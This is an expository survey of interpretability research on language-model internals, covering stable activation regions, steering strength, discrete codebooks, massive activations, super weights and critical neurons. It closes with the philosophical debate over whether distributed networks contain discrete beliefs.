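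Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved a model's internal state from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They took the residual-stream vectors a and b at the last token of the two prompts, just after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt with a replaced by a + t(b − a), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. For each t, they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its value at t = 0, as a fraction of the distance it moved at t = 1. If this vector moved steadily as t increased, a graph of the fraction against t would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

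One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word. In the smallest model, the graph for this pair was flat, then jumped, then was flat again. For another pair, a sentence ending in either "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the graph was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the states for "very" and "in" lie in different *stable regions*, while those for "mist" and "dust" probably share one.

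They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The jumps were steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, although this levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model. In untrained models the graphs were almost straight, so the architecture alone does not produce the jumps. They also mapped the space between the states of three prompts, colouring each point by which prompt's output it gave. The colours blended smoothly before training, then gradually separated into solid patches with sharp borders. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma models did not, and nobody has explained why.

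The regions may have less to do with meaning than these examples suggest. In the smallest Qwen2 model, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still mainly encodes which token is there. Two prompts with the same last token also have similar vectors at this stage, so their graphs may look straight only because the path between them is too short to show a curve.

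### Whether the jump is only a choice of word

A language model has to choose one token at a time, which can make a gradual change in its internal state look abrupt. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the space of possible states into regions, one for each token. Even a small change in state produces a different token if it crosses a border between regions.

Probabilities can also make a gradual change look sudden. If one word's logit minus its only rival's rises steadily from −10 to 10, the word's probability goes from 5% to 95% within the middle 29% of that rise. This affects experiments that measure the output directly. For example, *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) took questions such as whether cats meow, blended "cats" into "dogs" in 40 steps, and measured the steepest change in the model's output.

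Janiak and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing vectors before the model converts them into token scores. But the vector after the last layer serves mainly to determine the next token, so the jump could still arise in the final few steps. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, addressed this by recording every layer of GPT-2 Large. They found that the plateaus form gradually, with each layer making them flatter and the boundary between them sharper, so the choice of token at the end cannot be the whole explanation. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, as in the table of repeated rounds.

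They also found that the MLPs cause the plateaus. When they held the MLPs' outputs constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Janiak and colleagues also counted how many gates in the last layer of the smallest Qwen2 model changed sign between two prompts. Usually hundreds or thousands did, although the output jumped only once, so a boundary need not be the threshold of a single neuron.

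### States that no input produces

The vector halfway between those for "very" and "in" stands for no word. Training didn't require the network to process it in any particular way, so an abrupt change there may reveal little about the states that the network does produce. Heimersheim and Mendel said their own results might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar vectors.

Part of the problem is that the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 10 has a length of only 7.1. Shinkle and Heimersheim corrected for this by moving along an arc and adjusting the length separately, and they still found plateaus. But the points on an arc are just as unlike the model's usual internal states as the points on a straight line.

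A better control is to compare paths between real states with paths between artificial ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers made artificial vectors by shuffling each coordinate's values among real vectors, or by drawing random vectors with the same averages and correlations. They then moved in small steps around a circle through two vectors and measured how much each step changed the state a few layers later.

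Moving between two real states meant crossing a barrier, where small steps had unusually large effects. Artificial states generally had no barrier between them and lay in a shared basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where guessing scores 0.5. If barriers were just a side effect of unfamiliar vectors, the artificial pairs should have had them too.

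Finlayson and colleagues also report that later layers process artificial vectors more and more like real ones. Real vectors usually grow a little in each layer, while artificial ones often shrank at first and then approached the normal rate of growth. They interpret this as error correction. The evidence is indirect because two vectors can grow at the same rate without being close together.

These results don't show that a network ever crosses a barrier in ordinary use, and they don't rule out gradual change within a basin. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar states, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a manifold. Whether the change is gradual also seems to depend on the path. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model along a straight line, it skipped weekdays, but it didn't when they steered it along the curve.

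### Whether each feature has its own threshold

Superposition is one possible explanation for the plateaus. To filter out interference between features, later layers have to ignore small readings and respond to large ones, so each feature would have a threshold. A push along one feature's direction should then leave the plateau at a smaller size than a push divided between two features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They obtained candidate feature directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated early states in these directions and recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the network passed a set level. They then calculated an exponent, p, for each pair of directions. If p is 2, a mixture of the two directions doesn't have to be larger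 than a push along one of them to reach that level, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction. If p is extremely large, the two directions have independent thresholds, and an even mixture has to be 41% larger.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for the contrast directions, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.02 for random directions. All six models gave values above 2 for the contrast directions. However, a p of 2.30 means that an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger, which is far from independent thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher than they measured because their directions are only approximately right. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately away from the features.

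They also mention preliminary experiments in which some directions had a high p but did not otherwise behave like features. They accept that networks may instead pull stray states back towards a curved surface where real states lie, which would not require a threshold for each feature.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial GPT-2 states from sparse autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them like those around real states. This is some evidence against the view that a state is only a sum of such features, though the cause may instead be the feature dictionary or the combinations the researchers chose.

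### How behaviour responds to steering strength

If states have basins, a weak steering vector should do little and a stronger one should switch the model to a new behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the direction between complying and refusing in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed only the first answer token's state into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states of the following tokens also tended to fall in that basin. These later states are weaker evidence than the first, because by then the model's input included its own refusal.

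They also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that its state landed at the bottom of the next basin. On ordinary web text, the model's top choice was Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% with the best fixed strength and 58.6% with an untuned vector. Targeting the basins helped, but ordinary tuning provided most of the improvement.

Other studies report smoother responses to steering. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a simplified model the response follows a tanh curve, which is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. The context determines where a given steering strength falls on the curve. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) steered a single neuron and had three models rate how distant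 the replies were. The average rating generally rose as the steering strength increased to 0.4, with a few reversals.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, the largest of these studies, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) asked what makes a feature easy to steer. They used six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each set, they averaged the difference between the activations for the desired and undesired answers, and added multiples of this vector to the model's state. They then fitted a straight line to the desired answer's logit minus the undesired answer's, plotted against the multiple, and defined steerability as the line's slope.

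The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the variation within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features. So a feature may be hard to steer mainly because the examples give a poor estimate of its direction.

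The researchers fitted a straight line to measure the slope, so this result does not show that behaviour changes in proportion to strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the logit differences equal the strengths, the fitted slope is 1. The slope is also about 1 if the logit differences are −1.67, −1.67, 0, 1.67 and 1.67, which are flat at both ends and change only in the middle.

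Averaging can also hide jumps. If one prompt flips at strength 1, another at 2, and so on up to 10, the average rises in a straight line even though every prompt has a sharp threshold. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) describes such thresholds in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. A strength that works on the most resistant examples is too high for those that already lean toward the intended output, which become incoherent first.

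Some evidence suggests that individual responses change in jumps. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used a vector that pushes the model off topic and scored each answer from 0 to 100. Weak steering hardly changed the answers, while at intermediate strengths most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. The strength at which this happened varied by feature. But a model writes each word based on the previous ones, so a small change in its internal state can cause an early deviation that grows until the answer is wholly off topic.

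Nearly every study finds that the output breaks down when steering is strong enough. In the single-neuron experiment, replies at a strength of 0.5 became vaguer instead of colder. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies the strengths at which the behaviour flips, steering works best, and the text collapses. Models collapse at different strengths, so *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) set a safe maximum for each one by using the strongest vector that left at least 75% of the replies coherent. It rejected replies with fewer than four words, too much repetition or too little variety. Steering can do considerable damage even before the text collapses completely. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when researchers asked for the same behaviour in the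 prompt.

### Forcing states to be discrete

Another way to test how much gradation matters is to remove it. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the outputs of attention heads or MLPs with a sum of k vectors, or codes, from a learned list called the *codebook*. The network uses the k codes closest in direction to the original output, and each code is either in the sum or out of it. If k is 1 and two of the codes are (2, 0) and (0, 2), then outputs of (3, 1) and (2.5, 1.4) both become (2, 0), while (1, 3) becomes (0, 2).

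Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to trained networks, then trained the networks further so that they could adapt. One was a small transformer that had learned to predict sequences from a system with 100 states, where only certain moves between states are allowed. Without codebooks, it made valid moves 96.8% of the time. With one code for each attention head, it did so 96.4% of the time. Limiting each MLP to one code as well reduced this to 63.7%, while allowing each MLP 128 codes raised it to 95.8%. In the one-code version, many codes corresponded to particular states, and swapping the MLPs' codes made the network continue as if it were in a different state.

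Ordinary text was harder. A model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles correctly 50.5% of the time. With eight codes per attention head, its accuracy fell to 46.7%, the same as that of a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. With codebooks on the MLPs instead, accuracy was 42.5% even with 100 codes. A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost less accuracy, falling from 59.3% to 57.9% with eight codes per head.

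These networks show that a language model can work with discrete components, though such components can still have a very large number of possible states. Choosing eight codes from a list of 10,000 allows more than 10²⁷ combinations, enough to imitate a great deal of gradual variation. The networks also had to learn to work this way. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept the original model's weights fixed and trained only the codes, and performance was significantly worse. This suggests that the outputs of ordinary components don't already cluster tightly around a modest number of points, since a codebook should have been able to find those points without changing the model.

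## How a few components can change the whole pattern

Setting a single entry of an activation vector to zero usually has little effect on what the network writes. A few entries are exceptions, and in some models with billions of weights, removing a single weight turns fluent text into gibberish. Most experiments on these components measure only their influence. This doesn't show that they contain information the whole network needs, because a component can have enormous influence without representing anything.

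### Outlier dimensions

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT and related models, which fill in missing words, depend heavily on two or three of their dimensions. Each layer of these models ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every entry of the vector by its own scaling factor and adds its own bias. The paper looked for dimensions where both the scaling factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Only dimensions 308 and 381 of BERT-base's 768 met this criterion.

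Disabling a dimension meant setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in all twelve layers, which changes 24 numbers. Disabling the more damaging of two outlier dimensions raised BERT-base's loss in predicting missing words from 2.30 to 3.33, and disabling both raised it to 4.53. Disabling any other dimension raised it to only 2.31 on average. In RoBERTa, a similar model, disabling both outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. The damaged model put "dinner" in place of the missing word "action" in a passage that praised the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, action and horror.

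Kovaleva and colleagues also trained BERT-base further on standard language tests, then disabled the outliers separately and together, so we can calculate interaction terms. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, disabling outlier 308 lowered the score by 0.6 points and disabling 381 lowered it by 3.4, but disabling both lowered it by 20.8, so the interaction is −16.8. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the separate losses were 10.5 and 4.6 points, but the joint loss was only 8.6, so the interaction is +6.5. Disabling the same two components together can therefore lower the score by more than the sum of the separate losses on one task and by less on another.

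BERT could also be trained to work without the outliers. When the researchers disabled both *before* the further training, no test score fell by more than 2.9 points.

### From one weight to one enormous value

Larger language models contain numbers that are far more extreme. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these *massive activations*, defined as values above 100 that are also at least roughly a thousand times the typical size. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, one layer's output has about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is about 2,600.

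These four values always appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. An outlier dimension in BERT, by contrast, is large for nearly every token. The location of massive activations varies between models. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token, while in LLaMA2-70B they also appear at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "from". According to *House of Cards* (2024), they appear at the first full stop in Mistral-7B, unless the text begins with a special start token, in which case they appear at that token instead.

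Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to individual weights, which they called *super weights*. Removing one super weight from Llama-7B lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, roughly the level of guessing. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered it only to 69.2%. The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", at a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

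A single weight can have this effect through a chain of five steps:

1. In an early layer, a hidden neuron in an MLP becomes unusually active at a particular token. In gated MLPs, its activation is a product of two weighted sums, so it can grow very quickly. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the MLP's input controls whether massive activations appear. They appear when that entry is large enough or, in some models, small enough.
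2. The super weight multiplies the neuron's activation and adds the product to one entry of the MLP's output. To use invented numbers, an activation of 600 and a weight of 4 give 2,400, while the other products in the sum are around 1.
3. The residual stream carries the value forward, because later layers add only small amounts to that entry. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.
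4. At the next normalisation step, values of 2,600 and 1,500 give the token's vector a length of about 3,000, so an ordinary entry of 0.5 shrinks to less than 0.0002. The token's own content almost disappears, leaving a sparse vector that is nearly the same for every text.
5. Attention heads learn to give this predictable vector a high score. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch can put most of its attention there. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

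According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the fourth step makes sinks possible in Llama and Qwen models. Sun and colleagues found that the vector a head collects from these tokens is nearly the same at every position and for every text, so it acts as a constant bias on the head's output. Near the end of the network, the massive activations suddenly shrink. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a layer with negative eigenvalues, which make its output point against the massive value and cancel it.

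The two sets of findings are consistent. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%.

However, the chain explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy rose only to about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss. The weight multiplies the same hidden neuron at every token, so it may have other, less obvious effects.

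The link between massive activations and sinks may also vary. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. It also reports that the effects of holding the massive dimensions at zero or at their median depended on the architecture. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that a change to the attention mechanism suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place, so a sink does not always need a massive activation.

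### Three neurons and the capital of France

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that a model can't do without. They tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured damage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

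Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so the researchers searched in two stages. First, they ran the model on a 30-token passage, then 100 more times with random noise added to the input vectors, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity was at least ten times its normal value. This method assumes that the neurons most sensitive to noise are also the most important, so it may have missed smaller sets with the same effect.

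The critical sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, masking three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to 22,400. In Gemma-7B, masking three raised it from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. The abstract mentions a rise of 20 orders of magnitude alongside a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure is for Gemma-7B. A model that guessed at random would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, a few hundred thousand at most. The damaged Gemma's perplexity is far higher, which means it is extremely confident in wrong tokens.

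Qwen2.5-32B was less fragile. It took 45 masked neurons to raise its perplexity from 7.4 to 101, and the search found no set of neurons whose masking raised it a hundredfold.

The critical neurons seem to be a stable property of each model. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the search found the same three for sixteen passages in five languages. Neurons found in one version of a Llama or Qwen model were also critical in related versions with different training. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* likewise reports that a tiny set of "keystone neurons" is highly active across many tasks and forms mostly during pretraining, and that removing them makes a model collapse. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a handful of experts that matter far more than the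 rest.

Qin and colleagues illustrate the collapse with the question "What is the capital of France?", which they put to the DeepSeek model.

| Neurons masked | Probability of "Paris" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.738 | 1.03 |
| First and second | 0.457 | −0.17 |
| All three | 0.000005 | −12.21 |

Masking the second neuron lowers the log-odds by 1.2, and masking the third lowers it by 12. The third neuron might be ten times as important as the second, so the unequal steps alone do not prove that the effects fail to add up. But Qin and colleagues also report that masking any critical neuron by itself has little effect. If this is true of the third neuron, most of its effect depends on the others being masked too.

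An exact interaction term for three neurons a, b and c would be

F(abc) − F(ab) − F(ac) − F(bc) + F(a) + F(b) + F(c) − F(none)

where the letters in brackets are the masked neurons and F is, for example, the log-odds of "Paris". This takes eight measurements, and the example provides only F(a), F(ab) and F(abc). It doesn't even include the probability of "Paris" in the intact model.

For two smaller models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues measured perplexity with every combination of those neurons masked. The table shows the range of perplexities for each number of masked neurons.

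| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the effects of masking each neuron added up in the logarithm of perplexity, masking all four would give a perplexity of 19.6 in the smaller model and 13.9 in the larger one. Masking all four actually raises the logarithm by 11.4 in the smaller model and 10.3 in the larger. The four-way interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the effects of all the single neurons, pairs and triples, accounts for 10.6 of the 11.4 and 8.9 of the 10.3.

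### Two explanations of the collapse

Qin and colleagues suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit, in which the remaining neurons can partly compensate for missing ones until too many are gone. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, in which the neurons' contributions add up and the interaction comes entirely from a threshold in later layers. Suppose that each of four neurons adds 700 to the same value, and that later layers work normally as long as the value is above 500. Removing three neurons leaves 700 and does little harm, but removing all four leaves 0, and the later layers no longer work normally.

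Some models do have this arrangement of weights. Yu and colleagues found that both super weights in Llama-13B write to the same dimension, as do all four in OLMo-7B, even though each of those four is in a different layer. Qin and colleagues also found a threshold when they multiplied the activations of all seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by a fixed factor. Perplexity was 5.5 at full strength, 6.1 at half strength, 2,194 at 0.3 of full strength, and 3.9 million at zero. This doesn't rule out a coupled circuit, which could also have a threshold, but it means a large interaction term is not enough to establish that a circuit is coupled.

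It is also unclear what Qin and colleagues count as a neuron. They define one only by its layer and index, and they report over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. That is about 65 weights per neuron, but a hidden MLP neuron in a model this size has thousands of incoming weights. They may have counted the same unit separately at different tokens.

Most of the critical neurons are in the part of the MLP that compresses the hidden vector back to the width of the residual stream. If Qin and colleagues masked the output of this step, their "neurons" are entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, not the hidden neurons that localists defend. They would also be where massive activations first appear.

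Qin and colleagues say that the critical neurons are not just outliers in size, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but a network could depend on a massive activation at any precision. Their better evidence is that perplexity rose only modestly when they ranked neurons by activation size and masked up to 1,000 of them, which would be surprising if the critical neurons were simply the ones with the largest values.

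### Why most removals do little harm

The same study contains good evidence of robustness. When Qin and colleagues masked ten random neurons in one part of Llama-3.2-1B's MLPs, perplexity rose from 17.920 to 17.922 on average. Masking 100 raised it to 18.3, and masking 1,000 raised it to 113, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 trials. Perplexity can't fall far below its normal value, so a spread this wide means that a few trials went very badly while most did much less damage. The network is robust to most removals, but random sampling will usually miss the few that damage it badly.

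Removing some components is harmless only because the rest of the network compensates, which interpretability researchers call *self-repair*. For example, when name-copying heads in GPT-2 small are removed, other heads take over.

Normalisation can also cause self-repair without any backup component. Suppose two components support the same answer by contributing 3 and 4 along perpendicular axes. The vector has a length of 5, so after normalisation the contributions are 0.6 and 0.8, and a later layer that adds them gets 1.4. If the second component is removed, the length falls to 3 and the first component's normalised contribution grows to 1. The total therefore falls by 0.4 instead of 0.8, even though the first component's output before normalisation is still 3.

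Both kinds of self-repair make single removals understate how much a component normally contributes. Qin and colleagues say that masking one critical neuron is harmless because other neurons compensate, but they did not record what the other neurons do when one is masked. Masking one could also be harmless without any compensation if the neurons' contributions simply add up and the remaining total still passes a threshold.

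### Influence without representation

Removing a component usually eliminates both its average value and its variation across inputs, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' main experiment separates these effects by setting massive activations, in the layer where they first appear, either to zero or to their average over 100 texts. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests.

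| | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model works only if these values are large, but they don't have to vary with the text, and they hardly do. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B, for example, averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Values this stable give later layers almost no information about the text.

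Massive activations carry some information, because their presence distinguishes the first token from most others. Setting them to their average preserved that difference, so the experiment shows only that their exact size carries little information that the tests depend on.

This kind of constant is easy to mistake for a representation. Some image models have extra *register* tokens, and the researchers who introduced them suggested that they collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all the registers' vectors with their averages at every layer. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%, so it can't have needed much information about individual images from its registers.

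After the masking in the "Paris" example, the DeepSeek model also answered questions about Shakespeare, Brazil and Jupiter with the same string of backslashes, so the example doesn't show that the three masked neurons store French geography. Three of the 70-billion-parameter models scored zero on all seven of Qin and colleagues' tests, including a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. They scored below chance because they could no longer write an answer in the required form, so the scores don't show whether the knowledge is still somewhere in the network.

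*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes failed attempts to train only a model's super weights, using between 100 and 8,192 weights. If super weights did contain a model's knowledge, this might have been an efficient way to teach it something new.

The distinction also affects how we should interpret interaction terms. Almost any feature would have a large interaction with a massive activation, because no feature can have its usual effect on a model that outputs only backslashes. Such an interaction shows that both depend on the same machinery, but it doesn't show that the feature's meaning depends on the massive activation.

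### The objection to setting values to zero

The value is always about 2,600 during training, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state it was never trained on. The collapse may be due more to this state than to the loss of the component's normal role.

Removing the massive values from one of LLaMA2-7B's internal vectors would leave the model in a very strange state. The vector has 4,096 entries. If the ordinary ones are typically about 0.5 in size, their combined length is 32. Removing massive values of 2,600 and 1,500 therefore reduces the vector's length from about 3,000 to 32, and normalisation then makes every remaining entry about 94 times as large as usual.

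Attention also changes. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 4 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The sink gets 85% of the attention and the others share 15%. If the sink's score falls to 0, the others share 91%, so the head adds about six times as much of their content to the stream. If networks have stable regions, a change this large could easily move the state out of its usual region.

Sun and colleagues' control doesn't answer the objection. They set the same number of typical activations to zero, which did no harm, but typical activations are already close to zero. Qin and colleagues provide a better control, although they ran it for another purpose. They multiplied the critical neurons' activations by −1, which should also produce states that the network never met in training. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to 26 in Llama-3.3-70B and from 8 to 126 in the DeepSeek model. Setting the activations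 to zero instead raised it to 3.9 million and 21,900, respectively. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the collapse. Removing the activations' size did far more damage than reversing their sign, as one might expect if these neurons matter mainly because their activations are large.

Setting a component to its average instead of zero avoids most of the problem when the component barely varies. It also tests whether the network uses the component's variation, whereas setting the component to zero tests whether the network depends on the component having its usual size. The average has to be taken over the right tokens, since the average of dimension 2533 over all tokens would be far below 2,600.

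An average can also be a state the network does not normally produce, such as the centre of the weekday circle. So a collapse under average-value ablation would not always mean that the network lost information it needs.

Training a network without the component avoids the objection. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every attention head had its own learned bias. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. GPT-2 therefore doesn't need massive activations, and probably develops them because the standard design has no simpler way to give attention a constant bias. BERT's recovery after further training also suggests that the outlier dimensions were essential only to a network that had already come to rely on them.

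Qin and colleagues did not replace their critical neurons with average values. If perplexity stayed near normal after that change, the neurons would be constants, like massive activations. If perplexity rose into the thousands again, and the averages were close to values the neurons normally take, the result would be much more surprising than the original collapse, because three neurons would have to carry varying information that the model needs for almost everything it writes.

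## Whether beliefs and thoughts are separate internal states

Most of the candidate parts discussed so far, such as features and bindings, have about as much content as a word. A belief has the content of a whole sentence, such as "the car keys are in the refrigerator", and it can be true or false. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states *propositional attitudes*, because people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, they can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose that it will. A 1990 philosophy paper argued that if the mind is a neural network of a certain kind, beliefs do not exist.

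### The case against beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from a set of common-sense assumptions about beliefs that they called *propositional modularity*. On this view, beliefs have meanings, cause actions and further beliefs, and are *functionally discrete*. A person can therefore gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, and one belief can influence a decision while another has no effect on it.

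In one example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which of these happened.

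Older models of memory fit this picture. For instance, a semantic network has a node for each proposition. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, or check which nodes were active when the model answered a question.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted these models with networks that meet three conditions. The network's information is spread widely over its weights and biases, its hidden units have no meaning individually, and its designers offer it as a model of thinking itself. The last condition excludes networks that merely implement a symbol system, a possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed. Ramsey and colleagues argued that nothing in such a network is enough like a belief to count as one. If these networks were the best models of human memory, we would have to conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston, the substance they once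 thought burning things gave off.

They defended only this conditional claim and left open whether human memory works like these networks. Someone who is certain that beliefs exist can therefore accept the claim and conclude that human memory doesn't work this way.

### Two networks and one extra proposition

To illustrate the argument, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input was an encoded sentence, and the output was a number between 0 and 1. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two new propositions, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

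If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. An input of zero contributes nothing, so the network uses 41 of these 73 numbers to judge "Dogs have fur". It also uses 33 of those 41 to judge "Dogs have paws". No group of weights belongs to one proposition, and Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition caused one of its answers.

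Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, but with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. In a semantic network, this would add one node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a psychologically important way. Both networks have the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others, but Ramsey and colleagues concluded that these networks have nothing else in common that a connectionist theory could describe.

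The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ramsey and colleagues did not make Network B by changing Network A. Two networks that learn the same sixteen propositions will also end up with different weights if they start from different random weights. To model Henry's nap, one would take a trained network, adjust it until it gets one proposition wrong, and check whether its other answers stay the same.

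Beliefs can be functionally discrete, in that a system can lose one and keep another, even when every weight helps to store every proposition. Suppose a system stores two propositions, p and q, in the same two weights. It accepts p if the sum of the weights is positive, and q if the first weight minus the second is positive. With weights of 3 and 1, it accepts both. Changing the weights to 1 and 3 leaves the sum at 4 but changes the difference from 2 to −2, so the system loses q and keeps p.

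Researchers can now also measure whether different networks have more in common than the answers they give. Peng and colleagues found thousands of features shared by two embedding models.

### Finding beliefs at a higher level

Several critics replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs at the wrong level of description. Forster and Saidel designed a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, cites this network as proof that a representation can be functionally discrete without having a separate location.

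Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated some replies of this kind. They accepted that their networks might contain a hidden code with a discrete part for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to find it. They also considered whether a belief could be the pattern of activity in the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), and every other proposition has its own pattern. But a pattern lasts only as long as its input, and you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The network also has only one pattern at a time, while people have many beliefs at once.

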